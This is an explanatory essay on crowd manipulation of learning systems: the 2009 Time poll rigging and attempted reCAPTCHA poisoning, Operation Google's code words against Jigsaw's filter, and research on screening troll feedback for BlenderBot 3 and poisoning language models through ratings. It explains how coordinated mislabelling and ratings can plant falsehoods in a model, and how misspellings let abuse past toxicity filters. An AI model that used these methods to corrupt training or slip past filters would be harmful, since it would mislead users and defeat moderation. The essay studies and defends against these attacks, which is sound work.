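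Zombocom discovered that Time never blocked him, however fast he voted. He could cast about 5,000 votes a minute, so he decided to spell a message with the first letters of the top 21 names. He wrote two scripts totalling fewer than 200 lines. One voted down anybody near the top who was not among his 21, and the other moved each of the 21 up or down until they were in order. The letters spelled "marblecake, also the game". Marblecake was the chatroom where a well-known video attacking Scientology had originated, and the Game is a joke game that people lose by thinking about it.

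Lamere put the core group at about a dozen people, with about a thousand more running the autovoters. The group was much better organised than anything documented in Tay's case. It had a chatroom for recruiting, and different people wrote programs, planted links and charted the votes. But once Zombocom had his scripts, he could put the poll in any order he liked by himself. In Coding Horror's *How Not to Conduct an Online Poll*, the programmer Jeff Atwood argued that any programmer who understood the web would have thought of these tricks immediately, and he asked whether it was really a precision hack "when your adversaries are incompetent".

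### How reCAPTCHA learned words

About two weeks before the results came out, Time started asking voters to pass reCAPTCHA. A CAPTCHA is a test, such as reading distorted text, that people can pass but programs in 2009 mostly could not. The autovoters stopped working at once. As other people voted, the message turned into "mablre caelakosteghamm", according to Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009). The group tried to write a program to read the distorted words, but gave up after a few days and looked for a weakness in how reCAPTCHA got its answers.

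reCAPTCHA had a second purpose, which was to digitise old books and newspapers. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, in *reCAPTCHA* (2008), explain that two programs read each scanned page. If they disagreed about a word, or the word was not in an English dictionary, reCAPTCHA showed it to people. Each test contained this unknown word and a control word, whose answer the system already had, in random order. The system then worked as follows:

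1. If a user typed the control word correctly, it recorded the other answer as a guess at the unknown word.
2. It sent the unknown word to several users, with a different distortion each time.
3. Each person's guess counted as one vote and each program's reading as half a vote. A spelling needed at least 2.5 votes to go into the digitised text.
4. If the first three people agreed with each other and differed from both programs, the word became a control word for testing other users.

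Suppose the two programs read the faded word "morning" as "moming" and "mornmg". Three people type "morning", which gives it three votes, so it goes into the text and becomes a control word. If one of the programs had read it correctly, two people would have been enough to put it in the text. In a test on 24,080 words from the New York Times archive, this method got 99.1 per cent right, compared with 83.5 per cent for a standard text-reading program.

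The group could exploit the fourth rule because it meant that users supplied the answers for testing later users. Its members agreed to type the control word correctly and enter the same rude word for the unknown one. If they did this often enough, reCAPTCHA would start to treat the rude word as the right answer to many tests, and an autovoter could get through by typing it every time. They also liked the idea that the rude word would turn up at random in digitised books for years.

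### Why three answers are hard to fake

The attackers could not choose which unknown words they saw. If a share p of all answers came from them, each answer to a given word had a probability p of being theirs. The chance that the first three all were, and that a false control word resulted, was therefore:

p × p × p = p³

At p = 1 per cent, this is 0.01³, or one in a million.

Luis von Ahn, who led the project, told Lamere that reCAPTCHA served over 400 million tests a week and that the attackers had submitted about 200,000, equal to 0.05 per cent of a week's tests. The flood's share was probably smaller, since von Ahn also gave 200,000 as the total number of votes they cast after Time added the test, and they cast many of those later, when they had stopped trying to corrupt anything.

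The table shows the effect of different shares. It assumes three answers per word, so 400 million answers cover about 133 million words. The last column gives the number of people needed if each types 30 answers a minute for 40 hours a week. Thirty answers a minute was the group's top speed with software built for the purpose, so real attackers would need more people.

| Attackers' share | Answers a week | Chance per word | False control words a week | People needed |
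|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 200,000 | 1 in 8 billion | 0.02 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 million | 1 in 1 million | 133 | 56 |
| 5% | 20 million | 1 in 8,000 | 16,700 | 278 |
| 20% | 80 million | 1 in 125 | 1.1 million | 1,111 |

At its actual share of answers, the group could have expected to produce about one false control word a year. Von Ahn said it would have needed at least 100 times as many answers "to get any traction", which corresponds to the 5 per cent row in the table.

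Even that would not have brought back the autovoters. Von Ahn and colleagues consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program passes it 5 per cent of the time, so about one control word in 20 would have to be false. In their figures, roughly 25 per cent of the words in a book were suspicious and 4 per cent qualified as control words, so about 16 in every 100 suspicious words became genuine control words. For one in 20 to be false, p³ would have to be around 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008, so the attackers would have had to type about 20 per cent (p) of all the answers on the service. They would have had to do this for longer than a week, because reCAPTCHA already had a large stock of genuine control words.

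Vandalising books was a bit easier, because when people disagreed about a word, the system sent it to more people, which gave a false spelling more chances. If the correct spelling also needs three matching answers, the false one wins whenever the third attacker answers before the third honest user. By then, zero, one or two honest users may have answered, and the answers can come in 1, 3 or 6 different orders respectively. When attackers give a small share p of the answers, the false spelling therefore has a chance of about 10p³, or ten in a million if p is 1 per cent.

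These calculations leave out the system's other defences, so they probably overstate the attackers' chances. They also depend on traffic figures from von Ahn, who had an obvious interest in showing that the attack had failed. But even if he overstated the traffic tenfold, the group's share would still have been only 0.5 per cent, giving it one chance in 8 million per word.

The 2008 paper had already called this kind of attack "infeasible". Its calculation assumed an attacker who guessed the control words at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 and would get three in a row right only once in 10^15 attempts. That did not apply to the 4chan users, who could read the control words. The enormous number of other people answering honestly protected reCAPTCHA from them.

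### Vandals who don't agree on a word

The attackers also needed to type the same thing. Suppose vandals again give 1 per cent of the answers, but each picks a word at random from a list of 100. The first can pick anything, the second has a 1 in 100 chance of matching it, and so does the third. The chance of a false control word falls from one in a million to:

0.01³ × (1/100)² = 1 in 10 billion

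So agreeing on a word makes the same number of vandals 10,000 times as effective as choosing words at random. Real vandals would do better than random even without a plan, because many of them would think of the same few swear words or the same popular joke.

reCAPTCHA made this less useful. Its chief engineer, Ben Maurer, commented under Lamere's post that it had filters to detect people who always typed offensive answers. Another commenter objected that the word didn't have to be offensive, and that a "cabbage" flood would work just as well. Maurer replied that the filter was only one of several and that the attack was essentially impossible without it too. The commenter still had a point about the filter, but "cabbage" is a word that vandals would hardly all choose by accident. Someone would have to propose it and the others would have to go along with it, even though it was less funny.

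A lone attacker faces none of these problems with a bot that repeats a single message, as Tay did after "repeat after me", however many other users the bot has. Under an agreement rule, honest users count against the attackers, so small groups achieve almost nothing, but large groups do benefit. Doubling the attackers' share makes a false control word eight times as likely, whereas doubling the number of people dictating to Tay would produce about twice as many tweets.

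Requiring several users to agree on a phrase would not automatically have protected a chatbot that learned from them. reCAPTCHA chose at random who saw each word, so three friends had almost no chance of getting the same one. But Twitter users chose what to say to Tay. If it had adopted any phrase that three users sent it, three people from a /pol/ thread could have agreed on one and sent it within a minute. To prevent this, the developers would have had to pick the three users themselves or require a phrase to be common among all users.

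### Voting by hand

When the flood didn't work, the group calculated that restoring the message would take 191,209 votes, more than half of them for the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Zombocom's script could have cast them all in 38 minutes, while one person voting by hand at 30 votes a minute would have needed 106 hours without a break.

reCAPTCHA could not mark the unknown word wrong, so they often saved time by typing only the control word, and they wrote guidelines for telling the two apart. They also built a page that loaded three tests at once in the background. About a dozen people did most of the voting, with some help from /b/, and their rate peaked at about 200 votes a minute. A few spent more than 40 hours on it. The group then noticed that Time rounded the average ratings and used the number of votes to break ties, which let them cut about 30,000 votes from the plan. Other quirks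 in the ranking brought the total reduction to about 46,000 votes.

Time closed the poll on a Friday but left the voting URLs working, and by Saturday afternoon the group had restored the message. Time's *Quotes of the Day* (2009) announced Poole's victory on 27 April, with 16,794,368 votes and an average rating of 90. The runner-up, the Malaysian politician Anwar Ibrahim, averaged 47. Time said its technical team "did detect and extinguish several attempts to hack the vote" but did not mention the message, which *Time poll crowns 4chan founder moot ‘most influential person’* (Milian, 2009) reported the same month. According to The Mary Sue's *TIME Fondly Remembers How 4chan Hacked Last Year’s TIME 100 [Video]*, the magazine made an amused film about the affair a year later.

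Maurer pointed out that reCAPTCHA had done its job even though the group succeeded in the poll. A CAPTCHA makes each vote take some human effort, and the group had gone from tens of millions of votes to about 200,000. Typing by hand was enough to rearrange the poll because every vote counted separately, but it was far from enough to change what reCAPTCHA had learned.

The same effort also protected the agreement rule, which counted matching answers and had no direct way to count people. The developer Simon Willison doubted that anyone could design an anonymous online poll to withstand voting through proxies, which make one computer look like many. If programs can also pass the test, one person who can send enough answers can supply all three matching ones. This became a practical problem for later versions of reCAPTCHA. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of reCAPTCHAv2, which used pictures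 and a checkbox instead of scanned words, lists one program that solved 85 per cent of the picture tests in about 17.5 seconds each and another that passed the checkbox every time.

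## A later campaign: Operation Google, September 2016

Six months after Tay, /pol/ users set out to sabotage another company's AI, and this time they wrote down their plan. In September 2016 Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet, publicised Conversation AI, a program that learned to spot abusive comments. Jigsaw's president, Jared Cohen, described it as far more accurate than keyword filters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google subsidiary Jigsaw uses machine learning to fight online harassment* (2016).

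The users called their plan Operation Google. They proposed replacing slurs with the names of technology companies and products, such as "google" for a Black person and "skype" for a Jew. A filter that lacked these code words would miss the abuse, and adding them might block ordinary mentions of Google.

### A plan made in the open

Mic's *4chan's new racist code* dated a 4chan list of the code words to 21 September. In *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship*, Kantrowitz traced the idea to a discussion beneath a link about Jigsaw. Some of the posts were no longer on 4chan by then, but the 4plebs archive had copies.

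Some posters cited Tay as an example of how racists could manipulate AI. Tay was a poor precedent, because "repeat after me" worked without changing Tay. The posters would have had to change what Google's filter had learned to make it block the word "google".

The New Statesman, which named 8chan as well as 4chan, found that many users disagreed. Some doubted that ordinary people would join in, and others objected that writing in code was self-censorship. Several expected the AI to detect from context when "google" was an insult. They settled for turning the company's name into a slur as revenge, which didn't require fooling any software. One user told the others to use the word casually and "Act as if it's already a thing."

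This is much better evidence of a plan than anything from the day of the Tay campaign, although nobody seems to have assigned tasks. According to Couts's *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google*, participants did not agree on the list of code words. Disagreement was a bigger problem here than it would have been with Tay. Two people could use different tricks on Tay without getting in each other's way, but if they use different code words for the same group, their readers have to learn both.

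### Evading a filter and corrupting it

People can evade a filter by changing their own messages so that it misses them, which leaves the filter itself unchanged. Data poisoning corrupts the filter by changing what it learns, so that it also makes mistakes about other people's messages.

Suppose a filter checks each word in a comment and blocks the comment if people have marked more than half of the earlier comments containing that word as abusive. The users of a forum agree to call people "teapots". The insult evades the filter at first, because nearly everyone who mentioned a teapot before was talking about tea. To corrupt the filter, the users would have to get abusive comments containing the word into its training data. If 10,000 harmless comments in the data mention teapots, the users would need to add more than 10,000 abusive ones. The filter would then also block harmless comments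 about teapots, such as one offering a teapot for sale.

These two aims conflict. Once the filter learns to treat "teapot" as a slur and blocks it, the forum can't use the word to get insults through. Evasion also works better if the filter's makers don't know the code. Many reports described Operation Google as a covert way around censorship, but Couts thought, from reading the /pol/ comments, that at least initially the users wanted everyone to know what the words meant, because they hoped to make the AI connect them with the slurs.

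A filter that took account of the surrounding words could avoid both problems. It might block "filthy teapot" and allow "ceramic teapot".

### Whether Google's tools learned the code

There is no evidence that Operation Google corrupted anything, and it probably could not have done so from Twitter. SiliconANGLE gave the training material as 17 million comments from the New York Times and 130,000 snippets from Wikipedia discussions, judged by panels of ten people. In December, MIT Technology Review's *If Only AI Could Save Us from Ourselves* (2016) reported that the program was reading 18 million Times comments to learn why moderators had rejected some of them. Neither collection included tweets. The participants would have had to send coded abuse to the newspaper or post it on Wikipedia, and none of the press reports describes anyone doing this.

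Couts also predicted failure, for two reasons. The first, which was sound, was that Google did not use Conversation AI in its search engine and so was not about to censor its own name there. The second was that the AI could tell racist uses of "Google" from ordinary ones, but tests soon made that look doubtful.

Jigsaw released a public version, called Perspective, on 23 February 2017. It gave comments a toxicity score, and anyone could try it on its website. Quartz reported that it rated "garbage truck" 78 per cent toxic. It rated "Jews are human" 72 per cent toxic and a sentence saying the opposite 61 per cent. The system had apparently learned to associate some harmless words with abuse because they often appeared in abusive comments. /pol/ users had wanted it to make this kind of mistake about "google", but it made these mistakes without a campaign. The users had roughly understood the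 weakness, but Jigsaw was not collecting comments from the places where they posted their abuse.

Perspective also let users report that a score was wrong. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues pointed out in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) that people could poison the system with false reports if it learned from them. They did not test this. The public feature arrived five months after Operation Google began.

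Outsiders can hardly check now whether the campaign had a small effect. They would need to know how the system scored sentences such as "I'll google it" before 21 September 2016 and again a few months later. But the system wasn't open to the public at the time, and Jigsaw changed the model before releasing it as Perspective. The version Jigsaw showed a Wired journalist in September broke text into fragments of a few characters, whereas Perspective used a deep neural network. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw later updated the model without giving version numbers or disclosing the changes. Jigsaw will shut the service down on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

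### Evidence that people could evade the filter

The evidence for evasion is much stronger. MIT Technology Review's *It's Easy to Slip Toxic Language Past Alphabet's Toxic-Comment Detector* (2017) found that Perspective gave an established neo-Nazi number code a toxicity score of only 5 per cent. Hosseini and colleagues got similar results by misspelling words. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" lowered one sentence's score from 84 to 20 per cent, and putting a dot inside "stupid" lowered another's from 86 to 2 per cent. A misspelling that worked in one sentence usually worked in others, so people could have compiled a dictionary of them.

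Later papers found that the problem persisted. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) tested Perspective on 7,665 sentences and found that it rated hateful ones as less toxic when they contained coded terms instead of slurs or the ordinary names of groups. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports no significant improvement since Hosseini and colleagues' paper. None of these tests used the September 2016 model, so they don't prove that "google" would have got past it, but a filter trained on newspaper comments was unlikely to have learned to treat the word as an insult.

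Misspelling requires no coordination because any reader can understand "st.upid", but a code word works only on readers who know it, so somebody has to publish a list or use the word until people catch on. Lucas Dixon, Jigsaw's chief research scientist, hoped to take advantage of this. He told Roberts (2017), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Silence Internet Trolls?*, that the "dream" was for attacks to become so creative that nobody understood them any more. Operation Google's public list let people learn the code words, but moderators could read it too.

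### Finding the code on Twitter

In *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (2017), Magu, Joshi and Luo tried to separate coded hate from ordinary talk about Google and Skype. They searched Twitter for each code word, collected over a million tweets, and kept about 250,000 unique ones in English. They then labelled randomly chosen tweets by hand until they had 1,048 hateful and 951 benign ones. They counted a tweet as hateful only if it seemed to target a community. If someone used the code to warn a racist that people knew what it meant, the tweet counted as benign.

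The researchers first removed punctuation, very common words and rare words from the tweets. Their classifier ignored word order and recorded only which of the most popular remaining words in the training data each tweet contained. It was a linear support vector machine, which gives each word a positive or negative weight and labels a tweet hateful if the weights of its words add up to a high enough total. The researchers split the labelled tweets into ten parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other nine.

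| Label given by the researchers | Classifier said benign | Classifier said hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (951) | 715 | 236 |
| Hateful (1,048) | 175 | 873 |

The classifier got 1,588 of the 1,999 tweets right, or 79.4 per cent, which is respectable for such a simple method. This shows that the words around a code word often reveal that it is being used as code. The word most strongly associated with hateful tweets was "#MAGA", Donald Trump's campaign slogan, though even that correlation was weak, at 0.149. The classifier may therefore have been partly detecting people's politics as well as how they used the code.

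The classifier would have worked far less well as a filter than the 79 per cent figure suggests. Over half of the labelled tweets were hateful, but most people who write "skype" are talking about a video call. If 100 out of 10,000 tweets containing the word were hateful, then at the rates in the table the classifier would catch 83 and wrongly flag about 2,460 of the other 9,900. Only about one in 30 flagged tweets would be hateful. Blocking the flagged tweets would have given the /pol/ users much of what they wanted, even without any poisoning.

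Magu and colleagues used the classifier to find accounts instead. They ran it on 23,401 tweets and listed people with at least four flagged tweets as potential aggressors. This threshold helps protect people who use the word only occasionally. If the classifier wrongly flags a quarter of benign tweets, independently, someone who sends four has about a 0.4 per cent chance (0.25⁴) of being listed by mistake. But someone who sends 40 benign tweets about Skype can expect ten false flags. A threshold based on the share of a person's tweets that were flagged would have been fairer.

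About 9.6 per cent of the hateful tweets contained both "google" and "skype". In a follow-up paper, *Determining Code Words in Euphemistic Hate Speech Using Word Embedding Networks*, Magu and Luo (2018) suggested that people used several code words together to help the code catch on, since readers might take a single code word for a mistake.

They used this habit to look for unknown code words. Starting with 850 hateful tweets that contained "skype", they kept the nouns and removed those that were openly negative, too general or too specific. They measured how differently the remaining words were used in ordinary news articles, and linked words that appeared together in the tweets. A word ranked highly if it had strong links to other highly ranked words. "Google" ranked first by this method, compared with tenth by frequency alone. The method could not rank three of the other code words because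 they were missing from the news data. It could still help moderators after a group changed its code, since a classifier trained on the old words might miss the new ones.

### How long the code lasted

Magu and colleagues found that use of the code rose sharply in the first week of October and peaked around the 4th. They connected this with the second presidential debate, but the debate took place on 9 October. Press coverage is at least as plausible an explanation. Language Log's *Code* (2016) dates Kantrowitz's report to 1 October, and readers of the linguistics blog were discussing it the next day. Many people who had never visited /pol/ would have learned the code from the articles.

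It is less clear how quickly use fell. The 2017 paper says the researchers stopped collecting tweets on 18 October, "a week after the US Presidential Election", but the election was on 8 November. The follow-up describes data from September to November. If the October date is right, their data cover only two weeks after the peak.

Over a longer period, from 20 September 2016 to 9 April 2018, Xu, Yuan and colleagues found only 69 hateful tweets that used "google" in the coded sense (*Coded Hate Speech Detection via Contextual Information*, 2022). This count probably understates the word's use, because they searched for particular combinations of words and could not have found tweets that Twitter had already deleted. For another word on the list, they found 6,342 hateful tweets up to October 2019. Parts of the code therefore survived for years, but "google", which gave the campaign its name,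 seems to have largely died out as a slur.

Xu and colleagues also built a better detector. Their program represented each use of a word by its context, so "google" in a tweet about a search was represented differently from "google" in a threat. They trained it on 300 ordinary and 20 hateful "google" tweets, along with examples of three other code words. It caught 32 of the remaining 49 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about four of 9,700 ordinary ones. The test was easier than real use because the researchers had found the ordinary tweets by searching for words that fit the innocent meaning. Still, it would be much harder to make a filter like this block Google's name.

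### Planning without feedback

Operation Google involved more planning than the campaign against Tay, but its participants could learn much less about whether their tactics worked. Tay's users could see almost at once whether a trick had succeeded. Operation Google's participants could not test Conversation AI until Perspective opened five months later, so they would not have known if their abuse had, for example, raised the filter's score for "google" from 5 to 8 per cent.

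They could see their tweets stay online, but they could learn little from this because Twitter was not using Conversation AI and its own moderation was weak. Magu and colleagues cite a 2016 report that Twitter had removed only about 22 per cent of antisemitic content over ten months. Many of the coded tweets might have stayed up even with the slurs left in.

The visible results were other people using the code and journalists writing about it. Both encouraged participants to spread the words further, whether or not this affected the filter. The user who wanted "google" to become a slur "in a month or two" had set a goal that people could check without access to Google's software, and the campaign failed to meet that goal too.

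## Training a chatbot on helpers and trolls

Operation Google's participants could not send feedback to Jigsaw's model, but later chatbots included buttons for doing so. In August 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3, which let people give each of its messages a thumbs up or thumbs down, and planned to train it on these ratings. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) mention Tay in *BlenderBot 3* as a warning that some users would be hostile. A companion study tested how a chatbot could learn from the public when half of the users are malicious.

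### Simulated helpers and trolls

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) call honest users helpers and malicious ones trolls. Both groups label messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier is trained on these labels to judge new messages. If the trolls' labels cause the classifier to rate abuse as safe, a chatbot that relies on it may become abusive.

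The researchers simulated the users. They started with 30,000 messages from paid workers, half of them ordinary and half deliberately hard to judge, such as insults without swear words. They knew the right label for each, and 10 per cent were unsafe. For each experiment they drew 200 messages and shared them out at about ten per user, which makes around 20 users. Half were helpers, who labelled everything correctly. The other half were trolls of one type:

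| Type | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard troll | Ordinary | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Master troll | Hard to judge | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | Random 80% of the time |
| Safe troll | Both kinds | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Both kinds | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Hard to judge, all unsafe | Always "safe" |

They then measured the classifier's error rate on 1,000 new messages, of which 100 were unsafe. They weighted the safe and unsafe groups equally, because otherwise a classifier that called every message safe would be wrong only 10 per cent of the time.

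The error rate was 4 per cent when everyone was a helper and rose to 31 per cent when half were standard trolls, who made about 40 per cent of all labels wrong.

### Judging messages and judging users

Most of the defences relied on a second opinion. The researchers split the training messages into several parts, trained a classifier on all but one, and had it label the part it had not seen. They repeated this until every message had a second label, then looked for disagreements with the user's. They compared several ways of acting on them:

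- Per-message removal dropped every message with a disputed label.
- Per-user removal dropped everything from a user if the share of disputed labels passed a threshold.
- Combined removal dropped the worst users, then the disputed messages of everyone else.
- Soft removal scored each message partly on its own label and partly on the same user's other labels, and dropped those with low scores.

The table gives the classifier's error rate after each. "Perfect removal" means that the researchers used their knowledge of who the trolls were.

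| Method | Helpers only | Standard | Master | Lazy | Safe | Unsafe | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4% | 31% | 29% | 16% | 21% | 22% | 21% |
| Per-message removal | 5% | 19% | 18% | 8% | 20% | 21% | 31% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 21% | 38% |
| Combined removal | 5% | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 28% |
| Soft removal | 4% | 15% | 14% | 9% | 17% | 21% | 30% |
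| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that judging users works best, but per-user removal alone did worse than per-message removal against standard trolls, because it also discarded the fifth of these trolls' labels that were correct. The improvement came from using both kinds of evidence. Combined removal caught 83 per cent of the standard trolls' messages, although nearly half of what it removed was not troll data. Each run had so few users that differences of a point or two don't mean much.

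Nothing Ju and colleagues tried helped against gaslight trolls. Flipping disputed labels made things worse, and blending users' labels with the classifier's own predictions left the error at 21 per cent. They suspect this was partly because nobody had labelled messages like the trolls' correctly. That would explain why the checker missed some of these trolls, but not why per-user removal raised the error to 38 per cent even though everything it removed came from them.

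They considered gaslight trolls realistic, and Tay's history supports this. A /pol/ user who sends a chatbot coded abuse and gives it a thumbs up for agreeing behaves much like one.

### What a user's history reveals

Suppose the checker disputes 20 per cent of true labels and 80 per cent of false ones. If we judge each label alone, we lose one in five true labels and keep one in five false ones. If we instead check ten labels from each user and remove anyone with more than half disputed, we remove 0.6 per cent of honest users and miss 3.3 per cent of those who always lie. The last two figures assume that the checker's mistakes are independent.

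Here is what we would expect for four invented users:

| User | True labels | False labels | Disputed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, honest | 10 | 0 | 2 of 10 | Kept |
| Ben, consistent troll | 0 | 10 | 8 of 10 | Removed |
| Cara, troll with a new account | 0 | 1 | Probably 1 of 1 | Too little to judge |
| Dan, honest at first | 40 | 10, all at the end | 16 of 50 | Kept |

Ben's repeated lies expose him, so we can discard even the two false labels that the checker accepted. Cara has no history, so we can judge her only by her one message. If ten people each open an account and lie once, we should expect two of the lies to get through. We could ignore everyone until they had given ten labels, but we would also lose the honest people who visit only once.

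Dan's 40 true labels hide his ten false ones. Soft removal can make this worse. It gives each message the score

score = α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other labels

where "trust" is the probability that the checker gives to the user's label and α sets the balance between the two. Say trust averages 0.8 for true labels and 0.2 for false ones, α is 0.5, and we remove anything below 0.4. Ben's false labels score 0.2 and go. Dan's score about 0.45 and stay, because his other labels average 0.69. The same rule protects Ann when she gives a correct label that the checker finds unlikely, so we can't simply drop it. Looking only at a user's last ten labels would catch Dan, but only after he had given most of the false ones.

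The study's trolls behaved the same way from beginning to end, so it did not test anyone like Dan.

### BlenderBot 3 in public

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Users had to agree not to provoke it into offensive statements. If a filter flagged the user's message or the bot's planned reply as unsafe, the bot usually changed the subject. Meta retrained the model in large batches instead of using online learning, so trolls could not watch their feedback take effect.

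The bot still produced offensive replies. Fortune (2022) reported that after a weekend of controversy, Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, called some of them "painful" but defended public demos as necessary.

Users flagged very few of BlenderBot 3's replies as rude or inappropriate. Shuster and colleagues report that users flagged 0.16 per cent of 9,197 replies in a small trial before the launch. Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), gives a share of 0.11 per cent by 8 August, with 260,000 bot messages collected. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.10 per cent of about 2.8 million replies up to 17 November.

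These figures understate the problem. People whom Xu and colleagues paid to judge a sample found 1.1 per cent of replies inappropriate, about 11 times the share that users had flagged. The researchers classed about a quarter of all conversations as "adversarial", meaning that a safety classifier had flagged more than 5 per cent of the messages.

| Conversations | Inappropriate replies, paid judges | Inappropriate replies, flagged by users |
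|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.59% | 0.099% |
| Adversarial | 2.4% | 0.104% |

The bot misbehaved about four times as often in adversarial conversations, but users flagged it barely more often. People trying to provoke it presumably had little reason to flag it when they succeeded. A low flag rate is therefore a poor measure of how a chatbot behaves with trolls.

Xu and colleagues also observed that people had been much less hostile in the small trial, before press coverage and social media posts drew attention to the bot. Their paid judges' figures don't clearly support this. About 13 per cent of users' messages were rude or inappropriate in an early sample, compared with 10 per cent later, though the first sample may have been too small to compare. If publicity did bring in more trolls, they could have come without any organising, since they could all have read the same news story.

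### How Meta screened the feedback

Ju and colleagues had tried soft removal on real BlenderBot 3 conversations and found that it picked out bad messages better than judging each one alone. But they used 527 messages and looked for rude or otherwise poor ones, not dishonest feedback.

For BlenderBot 3x, the 2023 update, Xu and colleagues started with 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and screened them user by user. They used the ratings that remained to train a reward model, which predicts whether people will consider a reply good.

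| Reward model's training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All users' reactions | 80.7% |
| Users' reactions after screening | 82.0% |
| Paid judgements | 88.8% |
| Paid judgements and screened reactions | 89.2% |

Screening helped a little, but 22,928 paid judgements gave better results than four times as many public reactions. The comparison somewhat favours the paid judgements, because paid judges also labelled the test examples. To train the final chatbot, the researchers used a reward model trained on both sources and on existing safety data. They labelled the bot's past replies using this model, with help from a safety classifier, and discarded positive examples from users who had sent unsafe messages. They then trained the chatbot to make good replies more likely and bad ones less likely.

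In conversations that began safely, paid judges rated 94.4 per cent of the new model's replies as good, up from 85.3 per cent. The researchers did not train a version without the user screening, so we can't tell how much of this improvement came from keeping trolls out.

The researchers trained a smaller version of the chatbot to imitate users' messages, and its score from the reward model fell from 83.3 to 79.0 per cent. This would have been a poor method even with fewer trolls, because many ordinary messages were off topic or ignored what the bot had said. Many people thought Tay learned in roughly this way.

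### Organised groups

The trolls in the 2022 study never agreed on a topic, and an organised group could do more damage by choosing one. Suppose 10,000 people give a chatbot ten labels each, and only 60 of those 100,000 labels concern a particular game designer. Thirty members of a forum then each label five abusive messages about the designer as safe. They are 0.3 per cent of the users but supply 150 of the 210 labels about the designer. A checker trained on these labels may learn to mark the forum's labels as correct and the honest ones as wrong.

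If the thirty also label other subjects honestly, their histories will look fine. This takes little planning, because one person can post the target and tell everyone to behave normally the rest of the time.

Simulations of another system suggest that this is a serious weakness. Community Notes lets volunteers on the social network X write and rate notes that correct misleading posts. The system filters out raters who often disagree with the consensus. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran its published algorithm on 10,750 simulated raters in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. The filter worked while bad raters were rare, but when about 12 per cent of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, they shifted the consensus and the filter stopped removing them. The system then published no helpful notes.

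Those raters weren't coordinating on particular notes. Raters who targeted notes with a particular slant could suppress them when they made up 5 to 20 per cent of all raters. Combined removal worked against far more trolls in the 2022 study, probably because its checker had access to the text of the messages, while the Community Notes algorithm uses only the ratings.

Developers can make accounts harder to create. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found in a simulation that roughly a thousand votes could change the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI models. The defences it describes include logins, limits on how fast people can vote, and reCAPTCHA. These make it harder for one person to pose as many, but do much less to stop many people acting together.

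Dan's strategy has also become easier to automate. A program can produce the forty honest labels that a forum user would find tedious. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) describes how one person could run thousands of AI personas, each with a lasting identity and memory.

### Work since 2022

Researchers have since moved from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings towards learning from users' follow-up messages. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model use these messages to rewrite unsatisfactory answers, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. Its score in a test of users' preferences rose by 23.4 points with quality filtering, but by only 2.5 without it. The researchers mostly filtered the rewritten answers rather than the people, although they also left out anyone with fewer than three conversations or more than 100. They wanted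 enough history to learn each person's preferences, and did not test the method against trolls.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that needs no separate labels. The researchers showed a model the user's next message and measured how this changed the probability of each word in its original answer. If a word became less likely, training made the model use it less in future answers. Unrelated follow-ups had little effect, and even training on unfiltered conversations slightly improved results on some tests. But the researchers warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish honest feedback from malicious feedback. In one experiment, a model adapted so well to a simulated user's taste that after 50 exchanges its answers beat the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time. This is useful in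 a personal assistant, but would be risky if one user's exchanges changed a model shared by everyone.

Researchers still commonly give each person a trust score, an estimate of how reliable their judgements are, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses such estimates to weight each judgement in training, and warns that the estimates may be less precise when the data do not identify who made each judgement. This work is mainly about people who are careless or disagree, not people trying to deceive the system.

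*Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when that user can check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. This would help with code, because a program that fails its tests still fails even if a hundred forum users approve it. No comparable test exists for whether a joke is offensive, so a chatbot like Tay would still have to depend on people's judgement.

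## Steering language models through feedback and public posts

The public can influence a current language model by rating its answers, publishing text that its developer later trains it on, or writing posts that it reads while answering someone. Ratings and training text can change the model itself, as many people believed had happened to Tay, but only once the developer trains it again. Posts that it reads while answering don't change the model, but they can affect its answers within a day.

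### Teaching a falsehood with ratings

The trolls in Ju and colleagues' simulations mislabelled messages in general. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users could teach a model one particular falsehood that would then appear in its answers to everyone.

Their attackers could write messages and give a thumbs up or down, but they could not write the model's answers, so the model had to give a false answer before they could approve it. The researchers had the model choose at random between a true answer and a false one, and approved the false one whenever it came up. Training on ratings makes approved answers more likely. The random choice matters because there would be nothing to approve if the model never gave the false answer, and approval would change little if it always did.

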